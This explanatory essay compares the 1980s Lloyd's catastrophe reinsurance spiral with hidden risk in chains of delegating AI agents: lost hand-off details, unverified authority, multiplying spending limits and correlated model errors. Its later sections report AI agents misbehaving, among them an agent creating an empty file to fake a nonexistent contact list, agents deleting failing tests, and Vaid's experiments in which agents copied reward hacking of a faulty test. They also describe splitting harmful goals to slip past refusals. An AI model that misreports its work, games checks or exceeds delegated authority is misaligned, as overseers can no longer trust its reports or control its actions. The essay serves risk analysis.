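*A key round to the names* (Coyle, 1994) describes two other arguments that the judge rejected. The members' agents said everyone knew that this was high-risk business, but the judge found that even the defendants had not generally seen it that way. He also said underwriters could not defend themselves by pointing to equally poor standards elsewhere in the market, because a court need not excuse negligence when a whole profession has become lax.

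The judge in the Bromley case later said that an underwriter had a duty to know the syndicate's aggregate exposure and keep it under review, then estimate the probable maximum loss, and then buy enough reinsurance to cover that estimate. An underwriter who counted on other companies running out of cover first was relying on "luck not judgment".

In *Gooda Walker*, Phillips awarded the Names damages to put them where they would have been if their syndicates had bought enough reinsurance against five disasters, including Piper Alpha and Hugo. Coyle reports that the Names' lawyers valued the damages at £504 million. Bell explains that the damages awarded in the spiral cases far exceeded what the agents and their professional insurers could pay, and that the Names whose cases came to court first had first claim on the insurance money.

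These syndicates may well have been able to buy more cover, which was the basis for the damages, but the whole market could not have protected itself this way. Bain points out that a market can absorb no more loss than its members are prepared to keep. If a loss exceeds that amount, somebody's reinsurance must fall short, however carefully everyone has estimated their probable maximum loss. Phillips called the spiral market "an aberration" and said it could not have taken the form it did if everyone in it had been competent.

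Bell argues that the spiral was bound to collapse because some companies would inevitably miscalculate in such an opaque market. A few losses, not necessarily huge, would have been enough to expose them. The courts did not treat selling spiral cover as negligent in itself. The Names in *Gooda Walker* had not argued that it was, and Phillips concluded that a competent underwriter could include such business in a portfolio. According to Bell, nobody later challenged that finding.

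The record of one syndicate, run by the marine underwriter Tony Berry, suggests that individual care made some difference. It made a profit from its first year, 1983, until 1998. Phillips supposed that Berry had profited by selling low layers and buying cheap cover on high ones. Berry told Bell that he had never done so and credited good underwriting discipline. Either way, other syndicates could not all have copied him, because any loss that a well-protected syndicate passed on had to fall on someone else. Negligence helps to explain which Names lost the most, but somebody was going to suffer heavy losses because the market was so unwilling to keep risk.

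### Untangling the claims

Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on its business from 1988 to 1992. The spiral caused only part of this loss, since asbestos and pollution claims were arriving at the same time, some under policies that were decades old. In 1996 Lloyd's transferred its liabilities from 1992 and earlier to a new company, Equitas, which would pay them off over the following decades.

Equitas first had to work out how much money it needed, so it built a database of more than 5,000 reinsurers, 54,000 reinsurance policies and 664,000 lines of reinsurance, the kind of record the market had lacked. Even with this, it could not tell how many times each loss would go round the spiral, so its reserving team estimated what a disaster would cost the London market as a whole and then assigned each syndicate a share.

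It later emerged that some claims should never have been in circulation. Pinsent Masons explain that one group came from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Insurers had treated the seizure of fifteen Kuwait Airways aircraft and the later destruction of a British Airways aircraft as a single event, but in 2003 the Court of Appeal ruled that they were two separate events.

The number of events matters because a retention applies to each one. Suppose a syndicate with a £5 million retention loses £6 million from one event and £3 million from another. It can claim only £1 million from its reinsurers, because the second loss falls within the retention. If it wrongly combines the two losses, it claims £4 million, and its reinsurers may then include the wrong amount in their own claims.

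The other group of claims came from the grounding of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska in March 1989. In 2005 the Court of Appeal ruled that the original insurance did not cover the cost of cleaning up the oil. For years before that, reinsurers had been passing clean-up costs round the market together with valid claims. Nobody could separate the two, so companies stopped settling the claims from both disasters. According to Bell, the freeze lasted nearly ten years.

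In *Equitas v R&Q*, Equitas sued R&Q, a reinsurer, which argued that Equitas could recover nothing unless it proved what was due syndicate by syndicate and contract by contract. By then it was generally accepted that no one could reconstruct the spiral in that detail. In 2009 Mr Justice Gross ruled that Equitas did not have to trace each loss back to the original insurance. It only had to show that the loss probably fell within both the contracts the syndicate had sold and the reinsurance the syndicate had bought, and it could use an actuarial model as evidence.

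The judge chose the more conservative of two sets of results and found that Equitas could recover 86.5% of the syndicates' losses from Kuwait and 75% of those from the Exxon Valdez, which had run aground twenty years before the ruling. He accepted that the model was a reasonable approximation for companies without extreme or exceptional characteristics, but he also called the technique "complex, expensive, imperfect".

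### What Lloyd's changed

The market had stopped adding new business to the spiral well before this. After Piper Alpha, some marine reinsurers raised their prices by as much as 300%, though they left retentions extremely low. In the non-marine market, keeping 10% of one's cover became normal only after Hurricane Hugo. Prices rose by 1,000% between 1988 and 1991, and many companies failed or withdrew over the next year. Some of those that remained began excluding spiral business from their contracts.

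By July 1993, according to the conference report *XXIV ASTIN Colloquium, Cambridge, United Kingdom, 25–29 July 1993*, nobody was selling London reinsurers cover for losses they had taken on from one another. Reinsurers that still accepted excess of loss business kept the risk themselves. Leakage from the spiral was therefore 100%, so a new claim stopped with the first company it reached.

The spiral ended before anyone had learned to calculate the total, because too few reinsurers were willing to continue it. High prices did not last. Insurance Journal (2006) quotes a complaint in a summary on Lloyd's website that catastrophe reinsurance prices had not changed in eleven years and that policyholders were paying less than in 1994. Meanwhile, the collapse of the catastrophe spiral had not prevented companies from building another in personal accident reinsurance. Bell reports that a court found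 dishonesty behind this second spiral in 2003, and later judges called it entirely different from the catastrophe spiral for that reason.

From 1993 Lloyd's admitted companies as investors with limited liability, and Pearson reports that they soon supplied 80% of its capacity. In 1998 the government announced that an independent regulator would supervise the market.

Lloyd's also began to collect estimates of what a disaster would cost each syndicate. Verisk's *Why Lloyd's Underwriters Need to Consider Casualty Disaster Scenarios* dates these "realistic disaster scenarios" to the mid-1990s, after Piper Alpha, Hurricane Andrew and the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California. Each scenario describes a plausible but unlikely event, such as a windstorm in Florida. Under the current rules in Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*, every syndicate must report its estimated loss from a compulsory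 set of events. Lloyd's uses the scenarios to test individual syndicates and the whole market.

The early returns were apparently hard to compare. Lloyd's *April 2004 Realistic Disaster Scenarios* (2004) describes an overhaul intended to make syndicates' figures more consistent and model Lloyd's overall exposure better.

Lloyd's now also limits how large the estimated losses may be. Under its guidance for 2026, for most scenarios, a syndicate's gross loss may not exceed 80% of the sum of its assessed capital and forecast profit, and its final net loss may not exceed 30% of that sum. If that sum is £100 million, the syndicate may show a loss of up to £80 million before reinsurance and £30 million after it.

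The gross limit guards against reinsurers failing to pay, which a net limit alone does not. Suppose the same syndicate had sold £500 million of cover against a storm and bought £480 million of reinsurance. Its net loss would be only £20 million, comfortably within the net limit, provided every reinsurer paid. In the 1980s many syndicates assumed that their reinsurers would pay, without knowing who was reinsuring those reinsurers. The £80 million gross limit would stop this syndicate from selling so much cover, however sound its reinsurance looked. Anyone who sets limits for AI agents will similarly have to choose between counting everything an agent commits and counting only what it expects to bear.

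It is hard to tell how well the scenarios have worked. The spiral had stopped taking in new business before they existed, so they did not cause that. A better test was 2005, a record catastrophe year that cost the insurance industry $83 billion, according to Insurance Journal. Lloyd's survived it, but its corporate investors may have helped as much as its scenarios did. The losses also led Lloyd's to enlarge two of its main scenarios. Insurance Post's *Lloyd's to raise upper limit* reports that these two, including the Florida windstorm, went from $70 billion to $100 billion.

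In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon disaster, an explosion and oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, revealed another gap. i-law reports that five companies involved, including the rig's owner, Transocean, had cover that at least partly ended up at Lloyd's, in some cases with the same syndicates. A syndicate that had insured several apparently separate companies was therefore exposed to the same accident through each of them. The article calls the outcome a "lucky escape". Lloyd's asked marine underwriters for new scenarios.

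The methods are still changing. In 2026 the Lloyd's Market Association described continuing difficulties with modelling a British flood, and Lloyd's was revising its scenarios for cyberattacks. Lloyd's was also still relying on premium data alone to judge which non-natural catastrophes matter to a syndicate. That year it introduced a return intended to end this reliance from 2027, 35 years after Walker's committee criticised supervision by premium.

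## How does risk drop out of sight when AI agents delegate?

London's underwriters had written contracts with limits they could have added up, but when one AI agent delegates to another, the terms are often a paragraph of ordinary English that a language model has just written. That paragraph can leave out a risk without anyone being careless or dishonest, and the next agent may then never learn of it.

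Reid and colleagues list ten risk factors that make failures more likely when one company runs all the agents, and nine more that matter when agents from different companies interact. They stress that a system can have several of these and still work well. Three are particularly likely to hide risk: hand-offs in free text, delegates that assume upstream requests are authorised, and records that nobody holds in full. Tomašev and colleagues describe a fourth mechanism, in which agents readily pass on anything that isn't plainly forbidden.

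### Details that drop out of the hand-off

When agents communicate in free text, according to Reid and colleagues, neither can be sure what the other knows or needs. In their example, a contractor asks a company's general-purpose chatbot to arrange a flight to Sydney for a conference. The chatbot passes the request on accurately to a booking agent. But the contractor never mentioned a departure airport or a class of travel, so the booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive flying from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

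A reviewer would find no false statement in either agent's messages. The chatbot's summary matches the request, and the ticket matches the summary. If the chatbot had filled in a form with a box for the airport, the empty box could have prompted the booking agent to ask. In a paragraph, a missing detail leaves no visible gap, so it looks the same as a detail that didn't matter.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build AI agents, includes a system that loses details in this way. An orchestrator assigns coding work to a sub-agent through two free-text fields, one for the task and one for the context. Each assignment starts a new conversation, so the sub-agent has only those two fields and the files in the workspace. The orchestrator has no instruction to copy the exact format that the finished program must accept. In one case, it told the sub-agent that the text of a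 document would be "whatever is in the input".

The researchers sorted the resulting failures by which agent had the missing detail. If the orchestrator had it but never passed it on, they counted a hand-off loss. If the orchestrator had never obtained it, they blamed the orchestrator's questioning. If the coder had received it and still went wrong, they blamed the coder. They found hand-off losses in 29 of 292 builds, which is a minimum because they also blamed the coder when a detail arrived only after it had written the program. Someone with only the coder's log would probably blame the coder for all of these failures.

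Information that several agents need is especially easy to lose. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested 27 models on writing instructions for teams of agents. The models often left out shared background because it didn't belong to one obvious role, and they also sent instructions to the wrong agent. Budgets and confidentiality rules tend to be this kind of background, since they apply to every agent rather than to a single role.

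Longer chains may lose more information at each step. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that most of the loss came when material was compressed a second time, as happens when an agent keeps a running summary. A chain in which each agent summarises the previous agent's message may well have the same problem, and a test of a single hand-off would miss it.

### Warnings that stop nothing

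An agent can also pass on a warning but weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. The first agent notices that the security approval the company requires is missing. The hand-off mentions this but calls the approval a formality that someone can complete later. The last agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the summary anyway. No one has granted the approval, but a search of the records for the word "approval" would find it at every stage.

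Sun and colleagues divide a complete warning into four parts: the instruction to stop, the condition to meet first, the person who can meet it, and what the agent may do instead. To test what happens when some of these are missing, they varied the hand-off from one agent to another. The first agent correctly identified the problem in every run, and the receiving agent could not see the original policy. When the hand-off included the whole warning, the receiving agent never took the forbidden action. It often did when the warning was condensed, worked into an existing plan or left for somebody else to deal with.

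The last agent could avoid a forbidden action even when the hand-off it received was defective. When the researchers told it to check for authorisation before acting, it took the forbidden action in 1.6% of runs instead of 85.2%, even though about 95% of the hand-offs were still defective. Anyone judging the system by its results would have concluded that it passed warnings on properly. If someone later replaced the last agent with one that had no instruction to check, the same hand-offs would become dangerous. The tasks were artificial, and the last agent normally treated the hand-off as authoritative, so these percentages don't show how often this happens in real companies.

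Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the wider pattern constraint drift. They argue that a rule controls an action only if the agent has the rule when it acts, the rule is tied to the authority the agent is using, and someone can check the action against the rule and later reconstruct why it went ahead. In two of their programming examples, an instruction not to delete anything outside the login code becomes "clean up irrelevant files", and permission to inspect a live system's settings becomes permission to edit them. The finished program may run correctly even though an agent deleted a failing test or put a secret key in a message.

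### Requests that appear authorised

Even a complete and accurate instruction does not establish whether the sender had the right to give it. Reid and colleagues observe that developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. An agent that lacks permission to do something can therefore ask an agent that has it, and the second agent may comply. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, which affected other software long before AI agents existed.

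Suppose an expenses agent is allowed to read invoices but not pay them. It sends an invoice to the company's payment agent and asks it to pay that day. The payment agent has permission to pay invoices, and the request comes from inside the company, so it pays. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, but nobody with the authority to approve the payment has approved it.

The way agents communicate makes this harder to detect. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) examines a standard that lets agents from different developers work together. Under this standard, each hand-off is a new request from the agent that sends it. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, C receives a request from B. C can confirm B's identity, but that doesn't establish whether A, or the person behind A, ever allowed the action. Proof of the original permission doesn't establish who is presenting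 it, so C has to check both the permission and B's identity.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as an action with a verified sender that has lost its connection to the original authorisation. The paper notes that passing authority down a chain is not unsafe in itself. The problem is that agents often pass it on without narrowing it, so an agent assigned to summarise documents may also gain the power to change them.

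An agent's permissions can also change while it is working. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company's purchasing agent spends several days negotiating with a seller's agent over server hardware. During the negotiation, the employee in charge realises that the $20,000 spending limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. But the purchasing agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes a deal above the new one. In the agent's own log, the purchase would appear to be within the limit. The company would have to contest it through the marketplace's dispute process.

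*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) argues that checking each request is not enough, even if every check is correct and up to date. One agent may retrieve data from one source, a second agent from another, and a third may combine the data into an answer for the user. All three can act within their permissions and still reveal something the user has no right to know. For example, a company might let its managers see each department's total salary bill and the staff directory. Together, these reveal the salary of anyone who is the only person in a department.

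This can happen without an attacker. Tallam, who works for an AI company, reports preliminary evidence from a business platform that ordinary use already produces such failures. Permissions also go out of date as people change teams and administrators reconfigure agents, so a system can drift from what its owner intended even if no one breaks a rule.

Developers can make models less trusting. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, says that a business using Claude cannot give its customers more trust than the business itself has. If a customer's message contains text that claims to come from the business or from Anthropic, Claude should normally trust that text only as much as it trusts the customer, unless there is some verification. Claude can be less wary if the text only asks it to be more careful, since it would accept that request from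 a customer anyway.

This makes it harder for an agent to gain authority just by claiming it. But it would not have prevented the hardware purchase, because the purchasing agent's authority was genuine when it checked. It would not have protected the salary either, because the manager had permission to see both sources.

### Records that nobody holds in full

Reid and colleagues warn that when several agents work on a task, the information needed to explain a failure is scattered among them. In the business trip described earlier, Claude has the employee's calendar and original request, Egencia has the request as Claude worded it, and the booking agent has a fare and the authority to pay. If the employee ends up on the wrong flight, each of these records may be accurate, but an investigator may need all of them to find out where the mistake began.

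Even complete records may not show which step in a chain of delegation caused a harm. Reid and colleagues distinguish chains with gaps in their records from chains with complete records in which the decisive step is hard to identify. Better record-keeping can help with both. In other cases, no single step was decisive because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. An investigator can then attribute the harm only to the agents as a group.

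Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions, and a reviewer who faces constant requests may start approving them by reflex. A company could therefore have complete records, with a human approval for every important action, and still have nobody who understands what the agents did.

When a delegation chain crosses company boundaries, each company normally keeps its records to itself. The companies may also use the same words differently. One company's agent may set a "deadline" of Friday, meaning that the goods must arrive by then, while the supplier's agent takes it to mean that they must leave the warehouse by then. Both logs would contain the same word and date, so comparing them would not reveal the disagreement.

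Some companies will also have reasons not to share information. Tomašev and colleagues consider a chain in which A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C. B may not want A to know who its supplier is, and A has no contract with C that would let it monitor C's work. They suggest that B monitor C and send A an attestation, a signed statement about C's work. For example, B might attest that C completed the task with a quality score of 0.87 and used five hours of processor time.

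A now has to rely on B's ability to judge C. The signature shows that B made the statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that the statement is true. A can make little use of a score of 0.87 without knowing how B arrived at it. If C has delegated part of its work to D, A is relying on B's judgement of C's judgement of D.

Responsibility becomes more distant in the same way. If D causes a loss, A can hold B liable, B can turn to C, and C can turn to D, but A has no claim on D. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains, because nobody can reasonably expect the person who made the original request to audit a delegate several steps away.

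### The zone of indifference

Missing details and doubtful permissions would do less harm if agents stopped whenever a request seemed odd. To explain why they often carry on, Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on human organisations. It means the range of instructions that someone who accepts a manager's authority will follow without much thought. An employee whose manager asks them to move a meeting will probably just move it, but might well object to backdating a contract.

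In current AI systems, they argue, safety training and the system's instructions set the boundaries of this zone. The model complies with any request that does not trigger a firm prohibition. This can be harmless when one person gives one agent a simple task. In a long chain, though, a small misunderstanding can pass through many agents if every agent behaves as an "unthinking router" of the requests it receives.

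Suppose a manager asks an agent to reduce the number of open customer complaints before the end of the quarter. The agent asks a second agent to find complaints that are ready to close. The second agent selects those with no activity for 60 days and asks a third to close them. The third agent closes 400 complaints, including many from customers who were still waiting for a reply.

None of these agents did anything the company prohibits. Sorting complaints by date and closing them are both routine. The manager presumably wanted the company to resolve the complaints, but that purpose was already unclear in the first request and had disappeared by the third. Every agent could truthfully report that it had completed its task.

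Each agent may check its own part of the work, but none checks the final result against what the user wanted. Reid and colleagues call this the task verification gap. The system would even look successful, because the number of open complaints did fall by 400.

Someone could also exploit the zone on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a person with a harmful goal can split it into innocent-looking tasks for different agents. An agent that would refuse the whole project may accept its own part, because the harm becomes apparent only when someone combines the results.

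The zone of indifference is an analogy, and Tomašev and colleagues do not measure how wide it is. It presumably differs between models. They do give a reason to expect it to be wide. Models tend to be agreeable and to follow instructions, so they may be reluctant to challenge a request from a person or another agent.

Having agents question more requests has drawbacks. Anthropic lists asking unnecessary clarifying questions and assuming bad intentions without good reason among the behaviours that make Claude less useful. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests more often, but they also warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation may start approving them automatically.

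### A spending limit that multiplies

The three hypothetical cases below use round numbers to show how large a hidden total can become. The first involves a spending limit.

Suppose an agent has permission to spend up to $1,000. It starts five more agents to help with its task, and each of those starts another five. Every new agent receives the same $1,000 limit. There are now 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents, and together they could spend $31,000. If each stays within its limit, all 31 logs will show full compliance.

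One more generation would add 125 agents and bring the possible total to $156,000. In general, if every agent starts n others and this continues for d generations, the total is

limit × (1 + n + n² + … + nᵈ)

The person who set the limit probably meant $1,000 for the whole job, but the system applied it to each agent separately. Checking each hand-off on its own would not reveal the problem, because no agent gives another a higher limit than its own. Stopping the first agent might not help either. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has shut down.

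The $31,000 is the most the agents could spend, and on most days they would spend much less. But a single mistake can affect many of them at once. Suppose the first agent's instructions include "buy any data you need", and the agents pass this sentence down the chain unchanged. Each of the 25 agents in the last generation then buys its own copy of the same $900 dataset, for a total of $22,500. Each purchase looks reasonable in the log of the agent that made it.

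This is accumulation rather than a spiral, because the money leaves the company when an agent spends it, and the bill does not return to an agent that has already passed it on. Anyone with a list of all 31 agents could work out the maximum loss by adding up their limits, just as an underwriter with twenty contracts could work out the most that one hurricane would cost, but a list of the agents may not exist.

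### Three agents that use the same tool

In the second case, three agents do separate jobs, and each has a 1% chance of making an error that costs $100,000. The average loss per run is therefore $1,000 for each agent and $3,000 for all three.

If their errors are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Suppose instead that all their errors come from one shared tool, such as a service that supplies exchange rates. All three agents then fail whenever the tool fails, which is once in a hundred runs. The expected loss is still $3,000 per run, which is 1% of $300,000.

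| Result of one run | Loss | Independent errors | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent fails | $0 | 97.03% | 99% |
| One agent fails | $100,000 | 2.94% | 0% |
| Two agents fail | $200,000 | 0.03% | 0% |
| All three fail | $300,000 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Expected loss | | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The agents with the shared tool will often look safer, because more of their runs have no errors. After fifty runs, they have about a 60% chance of a perfect record, compared with about 22% for the independent agents. A company that judged the two systems by their records could easily prefer the one with the shared tool, even though its possible loss is larger.

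A company that has set aside $150,000 for errors can cover one failure but not two. It would run short about once in 3,400 runs if errors were independent, but once in 100 runs with the shared tool.

The agents don't have to share everything for this to happen. If half of each agent's errors come from the tool, all three will fail together about once in 200 runs. Even if the tool causes only one in a hundred of each agent's errors, they will all fail together about once in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent.

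Sharing a tool can still make sense. If the shared tool were good enough to halve each agent's error rate, the expected loss would fall to $1,500. But all three agents would fail together once in 200 runs, so the company would have to decide whether the lower average was worth the risk of a $300,000 loss.

To make that decision, it would have to know that the agents share the tool. Testing them one at a time would not reveal this, because each would have a 1% error rate whether or not they shared it. For this reason, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection. The shared dependency may be the language model itself, since agents that use similar models can fail on the same inputs.

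A shared dependency is even harder to find when the agents belong to different companies. An airline's agent, a hotel's agent and a traveller's assistant may have different names and owners but use the same model. Reid and colleagues (2026) expect that agents from different companies will often rely on the same commercial providers. A company cannot see that it shares a provider with others unless they disclose it.

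In this case, too, risk accumulates without circulating. The shared tool causes three losses at once, just as a single hurricane can hit the coastal houses, and none of the losses passes from one agent to another.

### Approvals without checks

In the third case, each agent in a chain receives an item, such as a supplier's bank details, and has a 10% chance of checking it. Otherwise it trusts the agents before it and passes the item on as sound. Either way, it adds its approval, which does not show whether it checked the item.

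The chance that an item is still unchecked falls by a tenth at each agent, so 90% of items are unchecked after one agent, 81% after two, and 72.9% after three. On average, it takes ten agents for an item to receive its first check, but about 35% of items will pass through ten agents unchecked.

Now suppose 1,000 items are faulty and a check always finds the fault. Of these, 729 will reach the fourth agent with three approvals. If that agent assumes each approval means a check was done, it will conclude that three others have examined the item, although none has. Each added approval makes the item seem safer and may give the next agent less reason to check it.

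In a straight chain, unchecked items can accumulate at the end, but no item returns to an agent that has already approved it.

A loop can form without anyone planning it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, note that one agent's output may later become part of another agent's evidence or memory. If the first agent then consults the second, it may get its own claim back and treat it as independent support.

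Something close to this happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. Reid and colleagues recount how, in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people for an event and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list, instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents, apparently including o3, spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

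Suppose the chain has three agents and the third sends each item back to the first, forming a loop. The effect on the arithmetic depends on what an agent does when it sees an item again. It may treat its earlier decision as final and add another approval, or it may decide afresh each time, again with a 10% chance of checking.

| Times round the loop | Approvals on an item | Unchecked if each agent decides once | Unchecked if agents decide afresh |
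|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 6 | 72.9% | 53.1% |
| 10 | 30 | 72.9% | 4.2% |

If each agent decides only once whether to check an item, later rounds of the loop add approvals but no checks. After ten rounds among three agents, the item has thirty approvals, but the chance that nobody has checked it is the same as after the first three.

Of the three cases, only this loop resembles the London spiral. The approvals are like the gross loss, which grew each time the same claim came round, and the checks are like the part of the loss that someone finally kept. An agent that decides only once is like a company whose retention applies once to each catastrophe. After that, the company passes on everything that comes back to it, and none of the remaining loss leaves the circle.

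Agents that decide afresh each time whether to check, and check 10% of the time, are like companies that keep 10% of every returning claim. In Stanard and Wacek's formula, 10% leakage makes the claims total ten times the first one. Similarly, it takes an average of ten approvals to produce one check. If the agents checked only 1% of the time, it would take an average of a hundred.

Even the 4.2% in the table is probably too optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that a repeat check is as likely to catch an error as the first. An agent that checks an item again with the same model and the same information may well repeat its earlier mistake. Thirty approvals from three agents that share a model could therefore provide little more evidence than a single approval.

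## What do experiments and incidents show about risk spreading between agents?

The examples of the spending limit, the shared tool and the chain of approvals were hypothetical. Since 2025, researchers have tested real groups of agents for similar effects, and some agents have caused problems outside the laboratory.

Most of this evidence shows that an error or a bad habit can pass from one agent to others, which doesn't by itself show that the total risk is hidden. London's underwriters, for example, knew they were passing claims to one another but didn't know what the claims would add up to. So for each result, it matters who could have seen the damage building up and whether checking the agents one at a time would have revealed it.

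### Errors that pass down a chain

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied why teams of agents fail. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 1,600 records of teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. Some came from the design of the system, some from agents working at cross purposes, and some from poor checking of the result. Weak delegation and ambiguous instructions were recurring causes. These categories help locate the sources of failure, but they don't measure how far a given error spreads.

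Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, traced errors through a pipeline of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked through it, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak filled these roles with GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations and gave each combination 673 questions on programming, logic and general exam subjects. Barrak marked the answer at every stage to see which agent had introduced an error and whether a later agent had repaired it.

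Later agents repaired many of a weak planner's errors but almost none of a strong planner's. On the exam questions, GPT-4o got 213 of 526 answers wrong as planner, and Barrak's accuracy figures imply that only about 84 were wrong at the end. Gemini got 58 of 789 wrong as planner, and about 57 were wrong at the end. Someone reading the log of the Gemini runs would see that three agents had handled every question, but the second and third reduced the number of wrong answers by only about one.

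Barrak also compared simple chains with chains that had defined roles, a fixed format for hand-offs and saved records. On the programming questions, a chain of three Claude agents went from 61% correct to 98%. On the logic questions, most combinations hardly improved. The better chains cost two to three times as much as a single model and were much slower. The method also needs the right answers in advance, which a company seldom has while its agents are working. All three models tested are now old.

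Xie and colleagues tested how far an error would spread through teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually repeated the notice or relied on it, even in teams that included a reviewer.

How far an error spread depended on where it started. In two of the frameworks, a central agent directs the others. An error planted in the central agent reached the whole team, but when the researchers planted it in a worker, the infection rate was only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other.

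The researchers fitted a simple model to the spread. If one agent reads the output of another that has adopted the error, it adopts the error too with probability β in each round. An agent that has adopted the error drops it with probability δ. A small error then grows if

β × ρ > δ

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its connections feed back on themselves. If five agents all read one another's output, ρ is 4. In a straight chain, ρ is 0 because no agent's output returns to an earlier agent. An error can still travel to the end of the chain, but it cannot be amplified through feedback.

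In this model, δ is the rate at which agents drop the error, so it plays the same role as leakage in the reinsurance spiral. Its fitted values ranged from 0 to 2.5% a round, so agents hardly ever dropped the error once they had it.

Those values probably exaggerate how readily agents accept false claims, because the error was in an agent's own instructions, which it has good reason to believe. When Xie and colleagues instead put a bare false claim into a message, it seldom reached the finished work. The main exception was one framework working on maths problems, where the claim reached the finished work in 47% of runs. But when the same kind of claim was presented as company policy, it usually got through in five of the six frameworks. The researchers had agents in three of the frameworks review their own messages before sending them, but this stopped such claims in at most 6% of runs.

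### What a 17-fold amplification means

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 study from Google, Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and design. They gave each the same tools and a matched computing budget. They report that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams under a central orchestrator amplified them 4.4 times.

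The 17.2 figure is an estimate, taken from the agents' logs, of the extra work that poor coordination caused. It does not mean that these teams failed 17 times as often as single agents, which would be impossible because single agents already failed 53% of the tasks on average. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, and the independent teams failed 63% of theirs. When the researchers analysed what determined performance, error amplification had no statistically significant effect once they had allowed for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

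The 17.2 figure also comes from teams whose agents never saw one another's work. The system joined their answers without comparing them. An error in such a team could not spread from agent to agent, and it reached the final answer only because nobody checked it.

Team performance depended on the task far more than the amplification figures suggest. In financial analysis, where agents could research separate parts of a question, centrally directed teams scored 81% higher than single agents, but in a planning game where each step depended on the last, independent teams scored 70% lower.

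### Different models, the same wrong answer

Different models often make the same errors, which limits the protection gained from using different models for different agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong options, chance would give 33%.

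On a second set of questions, which 349 models had answered for a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A firm that replaces its agents' models with the best ones available may therefore get fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors will be the same across its agents.

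The 60% measures how often two models agree once both have failed, not how often they fail together. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and a company accepts an answer when they agree. If their errors coincide only by chance, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and the company accepts a wrong answer on 0.6%. If they always fail on the same questions, it accepts a wrong answer on 6%. As with the shared tool, testing either model alone would not show which rate applies.

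Voting among models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the majority often chose a different one. Some of the shortfall may come from including weaker models.

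Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. This supports the earlier suspicion that repeated approvals from similar models add little assurance.

Their simulation of a job market comes closest to measuring how risk accumulates. Twenty firms rank the same applicants, and each interviews its top quarter. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the gap is error. Each firm rejects 75% of applicants whatever the others do, so its own figures would not show that some people are being rejected by every firm.

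### Cheating that agents copy

Agents can also pick up behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Most used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to write a program, but one of the task's tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

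Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An automatic check marked programs "accepted" if they passed the tests, including the faulty one. Agents seem to have read this mark as permission to cheat. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one sentence saying that passing programs would count as accepted.

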